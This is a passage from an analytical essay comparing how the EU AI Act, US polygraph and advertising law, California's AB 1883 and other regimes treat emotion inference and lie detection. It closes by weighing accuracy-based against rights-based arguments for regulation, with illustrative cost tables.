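Annex III lists polygraphs "or similar tools" separately, in point 6 for law enforcement and in point 7 for migration, asylum and border control. These listings also apply only where other law permits the use. A product like iBorderCtrl's would fall under point 7. The European Commission's draft would exclude police software that transcribes an interview and flags a higher or faster voice, as long as it draws no conclusion about honesty. The draft adds that police should check whether such a tool is an emotion recognition system instead.

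Lie detectors have one advantage over anger detectors under the accuracy rule, because an experimenter can know who is lying. O'Shea and colleagues assigned some participants to lie, so they could check the detector's results against who had actually lied, although a laboratory test is a poor guide to lying at a border.

Because lie detectors are listed separately, their providers can check their own systems under points 6 and 7. Oddly, the maker of a border lie detector could therefore face less outside scrutiny than the maker of a smartwatch that guesses moods. If the lie detector also infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, it should fall under point 1(c) as well. A public regulator then takes the notified body's place if police or immigration authorities are to use the system. A vendor would have a weak argument if it replied that its product only sorts answers into true and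 false, since a liar intends to deceive, but it would be better if the final guidelines settled the point.

Travellers would learn little about such a system from the EU database, because police and border systems go in a section that the public can't see.

### Models that nobody sells as emotion detectors

Multimodal models fit these rules badly. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on the intended purpose the provider specifies. Under the Act's definition, that includes what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and sales material. If a company sells a general assistant and never mentions emotions, the assistant is not a high-risk emotion recognition system, even if it names the expression in a photograph as well as a specialised product would.

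Suppose a call centre connects such a model to its phone lines and tells it to flag angry customers. The call centre has given the model a new, high-risk purpose, so under Article 25 it becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. It would need to document training data it has never seen. The amended article obliges the original provider to help by handing over documentation, explaining known failures and giving technical access. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

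Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its AI model, covering the information and access the provider needs. A developer that forbids emotion recognition has no reason to sign one. The call centre would then have to use a different model or break the law. The developer's refusal could do some good by keeping its model out of call centres, but only if someone noticed the customers who used it anyway.

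If the developer sells an anger detector it built on its own model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises it and is responsible for having notified bodies test the product before sale. A small company that builds the same detector on someone else's model would usually answer to a national authority instead.

Casual use is a harder case. A shop manager uploads a customer's photograph and asks a chatbot whether he looks angry. Her one question may not change the product's intended purpose, and if the chatbot is not an emotion recognition system, Article 50(3) does not require her to tell the customer. If she had used a specialised emotion recognition app, she would have had to tell him, although his interest in knowing is the same in both cases.

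A good reason to regulate by purpose is that a general model has thousands of uses, more than its developer can test. An accuracy figure for "emotion" would mean little without a specified use, such as monitoring concert crowds or answering a bank's phones.

The new ban on sexual images made without consent, however, also covers systems whose providers never intended them to make such images, if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for emotion inference could require general models to refuse when someone asks what a real person feels. Such refusals would stop the shop manager, but also a blind user who wants to know whether the friend across the table looks upset.

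## How have other laws treated disputed readings of the mind?

Most laws outside the EU restrict how people use a reading of someone's mind without deciding whether the reading is accurate. Some forbid certain people from using it. Others allow it but require evidence from anyone who wants to advertise it or rely on it in court. American lawmakers and judges developed much of this approach in response to the polygraph, an older machine that was supposed to reveal an inner state.

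### What a polygraph can detect

A polygraph records a person's heart activity, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then judges from the recording whether the person lied. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It found that the test can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the questions concern a specific incident, such as a theft.

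The National Research Council reported a median accuracy score of .86 across the studies. This is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing would score .5. The share of correct verdicts can differ from 86%, because it also depends on how suspicious a recording must look before the examiner calls it a lie.

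The reviewers thought such figures overstate accuracy in practice. Most laboratory studies used mock crimes, in which nobody risked prison, and studies of real cases rarely had a way to confirm independently who had lied. Polygraph examiners argue that the laboratory figures are too low for people with a real stake in the result. The reviewers found no convincing theory or clear evidence for this.

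The theory behind the test was weaker than the accuracy figures. The bodily responses it measures are not unique to lying. An innocent employee who fears being disbelieved may sweat as much as a thief who fears being caught. The National Research Council found no serious effort at construct validation.

Screening a whole workforce for spies is harder than investigating one theft, because the questions are vaguer and spies are very rare. A threshold strict enough to catch most spies would implicate hundreds or even thousands of innocent employees for each spy, for the same reason that the airport cameras mostly flagged harmless passengers, while a lenient one would miss most spies. The reviewers also worried that officials would trust a passed test too much and relax other precautions.

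The reviewers accepted the point, available to the polygraph's supporters, that people confess during the test, but found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with a dummy machine they believe is real. Emotion inference could be useful to an employer in the same way, since employees who think the software can detect boredom may try to look interested even if it can't.

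### The 1988 ban and its exemptions

The US Congress restricted lie detectors 15 years before that review. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) summarises the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which generally forbids private employers from requesting a lie detector test from employees or job applicants, using the results, or punishing anyone for refusing. The ban applies even if an employer can show that its machine works.

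The exemptions are large. The Act does not apply to federal, state or local government as employers, and the federal government may also test contractors' staff who do intelligence work. Private employers may use a polygraph, but no other lie detector, in three situations:

- They may test an employee whom they reasonably suspect of involvement in an incident that cost the business money, if the employee had access to the property.
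- Some security firms may test applicants.
- Some firms that handle controlled drugs may test applicants who would have access to the drugs, and current staff during an investigation.

The exemption for specific incidents fits the later scientific findings fairly well, because the polygraph performs best in those cases, but the exemptions for screening applicants do not. The National Research Council called the relevance of existing research to such screening "highly questionable", because the screening uses answers about the past to predict different behaviour in the future. The government also kept its freedom to screen its own staff for spies, one of the uses for which the evidence is weakest. Congress seems to have based the exemptions on what was at stake, with little regard to where the test works.

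Even where the Act allows a test, the employee may refuse it or stop it at any time. Employers must explain these rights in writing. Someone whose employer breaks the law has three years to sue for reinstatement or lost pay.

The Act did not take the machine off the market or stop interviewers from judging honesty by a candidate's face. Its definition of "lie detector", reproduced in GovInfo's *Definitions*, covers only devices used to give an opinion on a person's honesty, so software that looks for anger would usually fall outside it.

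Voice software may be an exception. The definition names voice stress analysers, and a federal regulation reprinted in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *801 2 definitions* extends that term to any system that uses voice stress analysis, whether or not it gives an opinion on honesty. A call centre that measured stress in its employees' voices could therefore be breaking a 1988 law.

In *Baker v. CVS Health*, a job applicant argued that an AI-scored video interview was an illegal lie detector test under a Massachusetts law because the software assessed traits such as integrity. A federal judge let the case continue in 2024, but the parties settled, so no court decided whether the applicant was right.

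### California's AB 1883

In 2026, California passed a law aimed directly at emotion inference. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September, after the Assembly approved the final version by 56 votes to 8 and the Senate by 28 to 9. The act gives no start date, so under California's default rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

It forbids employers to use an AI "workplace surveillance tool" on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting neural data. Neural data means information from measuring activity in the brain or other parts of the nervous system. An employer may not record employees' brainwaves with such a tool, even if it never infers anything from them.

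California's law defines a workplace surveillance tool as any system that collects data on employees' activities, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than a person watching directly. That covers cameras and call recordings, and probably software that scans messages. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the law as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data, but the enacted text is not limited to biometric data. Software that inferred an employee's anger from the words of her emails would seem to be illegal in California, whereas the European Commission reads the EU ban as not covering it.

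The law refers to "an individual's emotional state" rather than "the employee's", which may also matter. If a bank rated its staff by how angry their customers sounded, a prosecutor could argue that the bank was using the tool "on employees" to infer an individual's emotions, even though that individual is the customer. The bank would reply that the law exists to protect employees' feelings. The wording supports the prosecutor's argument, but a court would have to decide.

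The law is narrow in other respects. It covers public and private employers, including cities and the University of California, but an "employee" is someone already employed, so job applicants seem to have no protection. Independent contractors, pupils and customers have none either. The law imposes no duty on vendors. It does not define "emotional state", so whether stress or boredom counts is open to argument, and a vendor might claim that its product measures only how cheerful an employee sounds.

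### Safety and federal contracts

The safety clause is badly drafted. Under it, the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions whenever the purpose is safety. An employee could reply that the final condition also covers safety tools, so a safety camera is legal only if it doesn't infer emotions.

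The bill's history supports the employer's reading. Earlier versions allowed safety tools only if they contained no AI that made inferences based on workers' emotions or neural data, and lawmakers deleted that condition. The employee's reading would also make the clause almost redundant, since a tool that does neither of the forbidden things is already legal.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SmartCap, a headband for miners that measures brainwaves to detect fatigue. Because it collects neural data, a mine could probably use it only if the act's safety clause is read as an exception. Fatigue can kill people who operate heavy machinery, which is a good reason to allow the headband. But the same reading would let an employer call almost any stress monitor a safety measure, and the act does not require the employer to show that the monitor works.

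The second exception is for developing aircraft, or products and services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only to work under a federal law, regulation or binding contract, and only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply. A defence company could not rely on this exception to monitor the mood of its canteen staff just because it has a federal contract.

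### Penalties and enforcement

Under AB 1883, an employer may have to pay up to $500 for each violation, but the bill does not define what counts as one violation. If a call centre analyses the voices of 400 employees, the maximum might be $500 for using the tool, $200,000 for using it on each employee, or more if every call counts. All of these are far below the EU's €35 million maximum. A court can also order the employer to stop and award punitive damages and legal fees.

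The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce the law. The prosecutors' general power to enforce the Labor Code expires at the start of 2029 unless lawmakers extend it. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that enforcement would cost the Commissioner's office about $2.5 million a year, partly because the office mostly handles unpaid wages and retaliation.

Lawmakers removed the clause that let workers sue. Workers may still be able to sue in some cases, because the final text mentions penalties that "an employee" may recover, and another California law lets employees sue for some Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf. Without such lawsuits, enforcement will depend on officials finding out about software that employees may not know exists, since the act does not require employers to tell employees about it.

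### How the bill shrank

The bill's author, Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, started with a much broader proposal.

| Version in 2026 | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 12 February | Bans tools with emotion or gait recognition, most facial recognition, neural data collection, and inferences about protected activity or traits such as religion |
| 13 April | Bans inferring emotions rather than a type of technology, and drops a definition based on biometric data |
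| 18 May | Limits the facial recognition ban to inferences used for firing, deactivation or discipline |
| 2 July | Keeps only the bans on emotion inference and neural data, and only for AI tools "capable of" either |
| 13 August | Removes independent contractors and workers' right to sue |
| 21 August | Replaces "capable of" with "for", and makes enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional |

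The July changes removed the ban on inferring who might join a union. That ban was one of Bryan's main reasons for the bill. The act still bars employers from using AI to find out who is angry, but it does not stop them from predicting union support from other information, such as who meets whom, though other labour laws may.

Replacing "capable of" with "for" matters most for general-purpose AI. A multimodal model can name the expression on a face, so an employer that used one to check camera footage for blocked fire exits might have broken the August 13 version. An earlier committee analysis had warned that a security camera able to detect someone's unease could lead to enforcement. Under the final text, a prosecutor must show that the employer used the tool to infer emotions. That is fairer to employers but makes cases harder to prove, because the same software can be used legally or illegally.

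### The arguments for and against

The bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, argued that AI can continuously track heart rate, sweat and facial expressions, which no supervisor could do. It cited software that coached call-centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana on their tone, then showed supervisors which workers had received the most prompts. The federation also argued that such tools may misread cultural differences and label some ways of speaking "aggressive".

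The campaign group Oakland Privacy made the most direct rights-based argument, writing that how people feel on a given day is among the things that are "literally what privacy is made of". It predicted that businesses would cite convincing edge cases, but argued that employers could meet those needs in other ways.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted to keep tools that detect unsafe driving, shouting, calls for help or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They accepted some limits on how employers use the results, but opposed a blanket ban. Cities and counties feared losing routine security cameras and key fobs, and being sued under a vague law.

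The Chamber's examples are weaker against the final law than against the first draft. A microphone can detect a shout, and a camera can detect that a driver has run a red light, without anyone deciding whether the person is angry. The objection still has force where the emotion itself is the warning sign, as with an enraged driver, because the safety clause doesn't make clear what those employers may do.

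A Senate analysis of AB 1883 cited Cornell University research which found that people monitored by AI complained more, were less productive and were more inclined to quit, but reacted better when they believed the tool was there to help them improve. The last finding partly supports workplace monitoring. The European Commission's guidelines allow emotion inference for personal training, but AB 1883 has no such exception.

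### How much did the science matter?

In an April analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable practices". The phrase covered emotion, gait analysis, neural data and inferences about protected activity. The committee called the accuracy of the tools "an open question" but did not pursue it, because employers were using them regardless. It did not discuss the psychologists' dispute about faces.

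Doubts about the science therefore had little influence. The final act contains no finding about accuracy, and Bryan's statement is about invasiveness and discrimination. Accuracy mattered indirectly, because software that misjudges some accents more than others discriminates through its errors. But a vendor that fixed every error would get no legal benefit under the act, and the ban on collecting neural data applies before anyone has drawn a conclusion that could be wrong.

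### Evidence for advertising claims

US advertising law takes the opposite approach, regulating what the seller says about a product rather than the product itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for factual claims before they make them. Its 1984 policy statement on substantiation explains how much evidence they need. An advertiser that claims a level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", must have at least that proof. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

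The closest AI cases concern products other than emotion detectors. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of lacking evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised that its software could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, independent testing showed that the software was only 53% accurate on general writing, because its developers had built the model for academic text. An emotion detector trained on actors and sold for ordinary phone calls could have the same problem.

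The FTC judges an advertisement by what reasonable buyers would understand it to mean. A claim that a product "detects angry customers" could therefore lack a reasonable basis if the company had tested only whether the product agreed with raters. This standard comes close to requiring evidence for the exact claim.

However, advertising law mainly protects the buyer. A bank that buys an honestly described anger detector has not been deceived, and the employee the detector misjudges never saw the advertisement. The FTC also chooses which cases to bring, and it does not seem to have announced one in response to EPIC's 2019 complaint about HireVue.

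### Evidence in court

American judges have had to decide when a jury may hear evidence based on disputed science. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about a lie detector that measured blood pressure, a forerunner of the polygraph. The court excluded the result because experts had not generally accepted the method. Some states still use this general-acceptance test.

When deciding whether to admit expert testimony, federal courts now follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The judge considers whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether experts generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. Since December 2023, federal rules have stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony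 more likely than not meets the court's requirements.

If a prosecutor offered expert testimony that software found no remorse in a defendant's face, a judge would have good reason to exclude it. Researchers have tested plenty of such software and published their work, which favors admitting the testimony. But the known error rates mostly measure how well the software agrees with human raters, and psychologists do not agree that a face reveals remorse. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a lie detection test based on brain scans, partly because nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory.

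Under Daubert, judges ask better questions than most of the other laws here require, but the standard protects people only in court, so a recruiter can reject a candidate because of a score that no judge would admit as evidence.

### Warnings and withdrawal

The UK does not ban emotion inference. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against using "emotion analysis technologies", which it considered immature and potentially discriminatory. It said it had yet to see one that complied with data protection law, and that it would investigate organisations that used them irresponsibly.

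A warning can come quickly and needs no new legislation. According to the warning, organisations would also struggle to show that they use personal data lawfully and fairly, which British law already requires them to do. But the warning did not make any product illegal. In 2024 *Wired* reported that, in trials over the previous two years, cameras at several British railway stations had fed images to Amazon software that could estimate passengers' emotions.

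In June 2022, before the regulator acted, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop inferring emotions. It closed the feature to new customers at once and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. Its reasons included the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, doubts about whether the results generalise, and privacy concerns. It kept the capability for Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

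This was one of the products that had rated Black basketball players as more contemptuous than white ones, so the withdrawal removed a tool with a known problem from general sale. But the decision was voluntary and bound only the company that made it. Competitors kept selling similar products, and customers can now use a multimodal model for the same job.

### Other recent laws

Illinois restricts emotion inference in therapy, where the EU often allows it. A 2025 state law forbids licensed professionals to let AI detect their therapy clients' emotions or mental states. Lawmakers were responding mainly to chatbots acting as therapists, but the wording also seems to cover software that helps a human therapist notice distress. An older Illinois law on hiring is less strict, requiring employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews and get the applicant's consent.

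South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets duties such as risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which includes some systems used in hiring. The Act does not ban emotion inference, but software that scored applicants' emotions could count as high-impact because it was used in hiring decisions, whatever it claimed to detect.

China's 2025 rules on facial recognition deal mainly with identifying people. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots that took the opposite approach from California. They would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. A provider could do this from text alone, but the requirement depends on the software being able to tell who is in distress.

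### Who has to prove what

| Method | Who has to prove something | What they have to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US polygraph ban | The employee or the Department of Labor | The employer requested a test, used a result or punished a refusal |
| AB 1883 | The Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor | The employer used AI on employees to infer emotions or collect neural data |
| Advertising law | The FTC, though the company must produce its evidence | The company lacked a reasonable basis for its claim |
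| Daubert | The party offering the expert | The method is reliable enough for the point at issue |
| UK data protection law | The organisation using the data | Its use is lawful and fair |
| Microsoft's withdrawal | Nobody | Nothing |

The two workplace bans are the easiest to apply while the science is disputed, because a court can enforce them without deciding whether Barrett or Ekman is right. But they make no exception for products that are accurate. Accuracy does matter under advertising law and Daubert, and both require the side relying on the science to produce the evidence. However, an employee could use them to challenge a reading only if the product had been advertised or the reading came up at trial.

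## Should the law rest on scientific doubt or on rights?

California's AB 1883 forbids employers to use an anger detector on staff, even one that is never wrong. American advertising law wouldn't prohibit the same detector if the seller described it honestly. Advertising law addresses the objection that emotion inference doesn't work, which would make decisions based on it arbitrary, while AB 1883 addresses the objection that reading people's feelings without their consent is wrong even if it does work.

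### The accuracy argument

The first objection can be set out in four steps:

1. People with power over others should have good reasons for decisions that matter.
2. A score is a good reason only if it is a reliable guide to whatever the decision depends on.
3. Emotion recognition systems are not reliable guides to what people feel.
4. Decisions that depend on their scores are therefore arbitrary, and the law should prevent them.

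Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that policymakers too often skip this objection. They say even critics of AI tend to assume that products work as sellers claim, and go straight to debating fairness or misuse. In a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, they found 283 in which a failure of the technology itself had reportedly caused harm.

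One of their examples involves recognising voices, not emotions. A testing company used voice recognition to look for foreign students in the UK who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. If that means the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, between about 340 and 10,000 were wrong.

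The accuracy argument has a practical advantage, because the law already covers products that don't work. Raji and colleagues point to American rules on deceptive selling, faulty goods and fraud, and to due process, which bars the government from making arbitrary decisions about people.

Its weakness is the third step, which is partly a matter of degree. In the study of professional actors, a scowl raised the chance of anger from about a fifth to about a half. A manager who relied on that would often be wrong but would do better than by tossing a coin. Raji and colleagues describe some tasks as "conceptually impossible", meaning the data have no plausible connection to the thing predicted, and cite emotion detection in that discussion. That goes too far for emotion, since both camps of psychologists accept a weak link between expressions and feelings. Raji and colleagues concede that claims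 of impossibility sometimes rest on contested grounds and may need further evidence.

The third step could also become false. If a vendor showed that its software identified felt anger correctly 95% of the time, the argument would no longer be a reason to keep the software out of offices. It might even support using it, because managers also misjudge moods, and more accurate software would make their decisions less arbitrary.

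### Judging character from appearance

Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, try to avoid this weakness by arguing that inferring things like character, ability or future success from someone's body or behaviour is both impossible and unjust. They call software that does this "physiognomic AI", after physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from the face. They include emotion recognition and want lawmakers to abolish all of it.

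Supporters of a ban reject compromises such as consent forms and human review. If officials measured people's skulls with calipers to decide who deserved a loan, requiring a supervisor to check each measurement would make the practice look respectable without fixing what was wrong with it.

This argument is good for skull shape but weaker for emotions, because skull shape has nothing to do with whether someone will repay a loan, while a scowl has some connection to anger. Stark and Hutson write that these technologies are "no better at prediction than random number generators", but the research on faces doesn't support that claim for emotion.

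Their comparison does fit products that infer character from emotion. They describe hiring software that assesses a candidate from a 30-second recording of her face and voice. Even if the software correctly detected that she looked tense, that would be very little evidence of what she is like to work with.

### The rights argument

The second objection does not depend on how often the software is wrong:

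1. People have a strong interest in deciding who learns what they feel.
2. Software that infers feelings without free consent overrides that interest, even when it is right.
3. Only an important purpose can justify this, and only if less intrusive means would not achieve it.
4. Monitoring employees' moods serves no such purpose.
5. The law should therefore forbid it, however accurate it becomes.

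Accuracy still matters a little in the third step, because a system that doesn't work can't achieve an important purpose. But better accuracy alone can't justify a system that has no such purpose.

Inferring someone's feelings without consent is not always wrong. People read each other's faces all day without asking, and a manager who sees that an employee is close to tears and offers her the afternoon off has done nothing wrong.

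A defender of the rights argument has to explain how being monitored by software differs from being watched by a manager. An employee can see her manager looking, and she can turn away, explain herself, or read the manager's face in return. The manager notices a few moments a week and forgets most of them, whereas software can record every minute of every employee's day. Some software also uses signals that colleagues can't see and that she can't control, such as her pulse.

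A perceptive manager might keep a secret diary of every employee's moods and consult it before deciding on promotions. Most employees would object, although no machine is involved. So the problem seems to be less the inference than the lasting, one-sided record held by someone with power. That explains why an app that names a friend's expression for an autistic user and stores nothing seems fairly harmless. It also implies that an employer who searches private messages for signs of anger does something just as bad as the manager, though the European Commission reads the EU ban as not covering this.

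Medical use fits this narrower version of the argument. A patient can normally refuse, and her doctor must keep the result confidential and use it for her benefit. When a patient can't consent, as with a baby, the doctor must still act in the patient's interests. The medical exception depends on the relationship between doctor and patient, so a hospital could not rely on it to score its nurses' moods.

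An employee's consent counts for less because she could lose her job for refusing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Hungarian authority similarly wanted Budapest Bank to weigh employees' interests separately because their subordinate position made them vulnerable.

### Affective sovereignty

Kim (2026) makes a newer version of the rights argument in *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, proposing a right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions, which Kim calls "affective sovereignty". The paper describes software that rejected a job candidate after scoring her "enthusiasm" as low. She said she had been nervous and that people in her culture show respect through restraint, but she had no way to contest the score.

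Kim also designed a system around this right. It penalizes ordinary prediction errors, contradicting what users say they feel, and manipulating them. When it is unsure, it asks the user. In a simulation, the system contradicted users in 14.1% of cases, down from 32.4%. It left about 70% of decisions to the user, which Kim regards as respect rather than inefficiency. But if the software has to ask seven times out of ten, an employer could just ask every time without it. Nobody has yet tested the design on people.

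Inoshita tries to derive the same right from the limits of measurement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If 60% of raters would call a face angry and 40% would call it focused, asking more raters will measure that split more precisely but will never turn it into one answer.
2. Nobody should treat an instrument as the authority on something it can't measure. A kitchen scale marked in grams can't settle a difference of half a gram.
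3. The person herself knows her history and situation best, and other people's wrong labels can distort how she sees herself.
4. She should therefore have the final say about what her emotion means.

Inoshita does not object to software that reads emotions, as long as people can correct or reject the label. This position does not depend on people always being right about themselves, because the final say over the label is more like a responsibility that someone has to hold.

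The problem is the argument's first step, which depends on whether observers agree. Raters may disagree about a woman's face even when she knows she is furious. Agreement is a bigger problem for the argument. Inoshita accepts that a system may have some limited authority when raters hardly disagree, but raters can all be wrong. People who see only the close-up of Serena Williams, for example, can all mistake her triumph for rage. The argument would therefore give software the most authority where raters share the strongest stereotypes.

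Kim (2026), in *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, welcomes Inoshita's work but argues that the right should not rest on it alone. For Kim, a very reliable system might justify a warning or some limited action, but predicting a feeling well does not give anyone authority over what it means. This argument for the right seems stronger because it would still hold if measurement improved, but Kim has to defend it as a moral claim, without statistical support.

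Giving people the last word on their own feelings also doesn't prevent others from acting on a machine's reading. If a monitor indicates severe stress in a crane operator who insists he is calm, his employer can accept that he is the authority on his feelings and still stop the crane.

### Can the two arguments be combined?

Critics of emotion inference often argue both that the science is doubtful and that the software violates people's rights. These arguments can seem contradictory, because software that can't detect anger can't expose anyone's anger. Raji and colleagues borrow the word "criti-hype" for criticizing a product as if the seller's boasts were true, and warn that many fears about AI could come true only if the product worked.

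A critic can object to the software without contradiction whether it works or not, because decisions based on it are arbitrary if it fails, and it exposes what people want to keep private if it succeeds. Real software sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees were secretly angry about new shifts, for example, it might identify some of them and misread others.

| Software | Angry employees exposed | Other employees wrongly labelled angry |
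| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak: flags 60% of the angry and 20% of the rest | 60 | 180 |
| Strong: flags 95% of the angry and 1% of the rest | 95 | 9 |

The more accurate software falsely labels 171 fewer people but exposes the real feelings of 35 more. Someone who cares only about errors would call this a great improvement, but those 35 people might disagree.

The dilemma does not apply to every use of emotion inference. A patient who freely chooses an accurate test suffers neither harm, so anyone who wants to ban all uses needs another argument.

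Lawmakers who rely on both arguments should also explain how the two relate. The recital behind the EU's ban cites weak science and unequal power but doesn't specify whether either would be enough alone. A vendor that one day proved its accuracy could argue in court that half the justification was gone and that judges should read the ban narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum considers unequal power the main reason, and stating this in the recital would have removed the doubt.

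### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Lawmakers have to decide before the science is settled, and they can make two mistakes. They can allow a use that does more harm than good, or forbid one that would have done more good than harm. If p is the probability that a use would do more good than harm, then:

expected cost of allowing = (1 − p) × cost of wrongly allowing

expected cost of forbidding = p × cost of wrongly forbidding

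The table compares three uses of emotion-reading AI. A call-centre manager receives a weekly mood score for each employee, based on their voice. Police at a demonstration receive an alert when cameras detect that the crowd is turning hostile. A doctor's surgery offers patients a depression screen that analyses a voice recording, and a high score leads to a talk with the doctor. For all three, p is 30%, and the harms are in invented units.

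| Use | Cost of wrongly allowing | Cost of wrongly forbidding | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of forbidding | Allow if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mood score | 90 | 10 | 63 | 3 | 90% |
| Crowd alert | 60 | 40 | 42 | 12 | 60% |
| Depression screen | 20 | 80 | 14 | 24 | 20% |

An inaccurate mood score harms employees week after week, and managers can ask them how they are instead. A false crowd alert could lead police to charge peaceful demonstrators, though missing real violence is also serious. A false alarm from the depression screen leads to an unnecessary appointment, but a missed case can be fatal. The same scientific doubt therefore supports forbidding mood scores and crowd alerts while allowing the depression screen.

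The result depends heavily on the invented loss figures. If doctors treated a low score as proof that a patient was well, a bad screen could stop ill people from getting help. Raising the loss from a bad screen from 20 to 80 would bring the expected loss from allowing screening to 56, and forbidding it would be the better choice. A rule that doctors never end the conversation because of a low score could matter as much as better accuracy.

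The rights argument adds a harm that remains even when the software works. Suppose the loss of privacy from mood scores does 15 units of harm. Banning the scores can never do more than 10, even if lawmakers are certain that they work, so no degree of accuracy would justify using them. A stricter defender of rights would refuse to weigh these harms at all, because doing so implies that a large enough benefit would entitle an employer to invade its staff's privacy.

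The law also needs a default for uses that nobody has tested properly. It makes sense to put the burden of testing on the vendor, even for the depression screen. The vendor makes the money, and because it has the product and the data, it can run a test far more cheaply than a patient or an employee could. Raji and colleagues likewise want adequate assessment to be a minimum requirement before companies deploy AI widely.

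Stark and Hutson distrust any system that weighs evidence product by product. They fear a "battle of physiognomic substantiation" in which regulators have to fight every new product while developers gain power and respectability. They would rather have lawmakers declare the whole category unfair and deceptive, as a 2020 bill in Washington State proposed for AI profiling in some settings. Their fear is realistic if products stay on sale until a regulator proves they don't work. It is less realistic if vendors must prove their claims before selling, though regulators would still need experts who can tell good evidence from bad.

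### Would a ban stop the research?

Some researchers hope that large studies will show how much faces, voices and context reveal about emotions. A ban that stopped such studies could become permanent, because no one could find out whether it was still needed.

With the same invented numbers, losing the research would matter a lot for the crowd alert and the depression screen but hardly at all for the mood score. Suppose a trial means a loss of 2 units and settles whether a use does more good than harm. Lawmakers who run it first lose only those 2 units, because they then choose correctly. Without the trial, the better choice has an expected loss of 3 units for the mood score, 12 for the crowd alert and 14 for the depression screen.

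A ban on selling or using a product need not stop research on it. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A psychologist can still film consenting volunteers and ask them what they felt. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that even the EU's data protection authorities, which called for a general ban on emotion inference, wanted exceptions for health and research.

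A ban can still reduce research funding, because companies have less reason to pay for studies of products they can't sell. It also makes recordings from real workplaces harder to get. Both losses matter, but years of unrestricted sales did not produce the missing studies either. Wong and colleagues found that fewer speech researchers collected their own data after 2016, while one set of actors' recordings grew to almost 60% of the data used. They ask researchers to choose a specific use and gather suitable speech for it, for example by recording consenting volunteers who believe they are talking to a computer. No emotion ban prevents this kind of study, which is the kind that developers and clinicians who want validated products need most.

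### Five ways to write the law

Lawmakers can choose among at least five designs, which would treat the three uses very differently.

| Design | Employee's mood score | Police crowd alert | Depression screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban at work and in education | Illegal | Legal | Legal at a doctor's surgery, but not if an employer uses it to monitor staff |
| Ban on all uses | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal, even if the patient asks for it |
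| Approval after validation | Legal if it reliably shows how employees feel | Legal if alerts reliably come before violence | Legal if it finds patients whom doctors then diagnose |
| Liability for unsupported claims | Legal, but the vendor risks a lawsuit if it exaggerates | Legal, with the same risk | Legal, with the same risk |
| Disclosure with consent | Legal if employees sign, though few can afford to refuse | Unworkable, because nobody can ask a whole crowd | Legal if the patient agrees |

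A ban by setting suits the mood score best. An inspector only has to find the software, not measure how well it works, and employees don't have to object one by one. Requiring approval would be wrong here, because a vendor would earn it by making the software better at exposing feelings that employees want to hide. However, a ban by setting offers no protection elsewhere, including from the police.

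A ban on all uses avoids disputes about where work ends or what counts as medical. It also has precedents. Stark and Hutson cite a Georgia law that lets counties prohibit paid phrenology, along with fortune-telling and palm-reading. But a total ban would take the depression screen away from patients who want it. Stark and Hutson dismiss uses that help disabled people, arguing that phrenologists also believed they were doing good. The phrenologists' mistake about skulls, however, doesn't show that a voice recording can't help a doctor notice depression.

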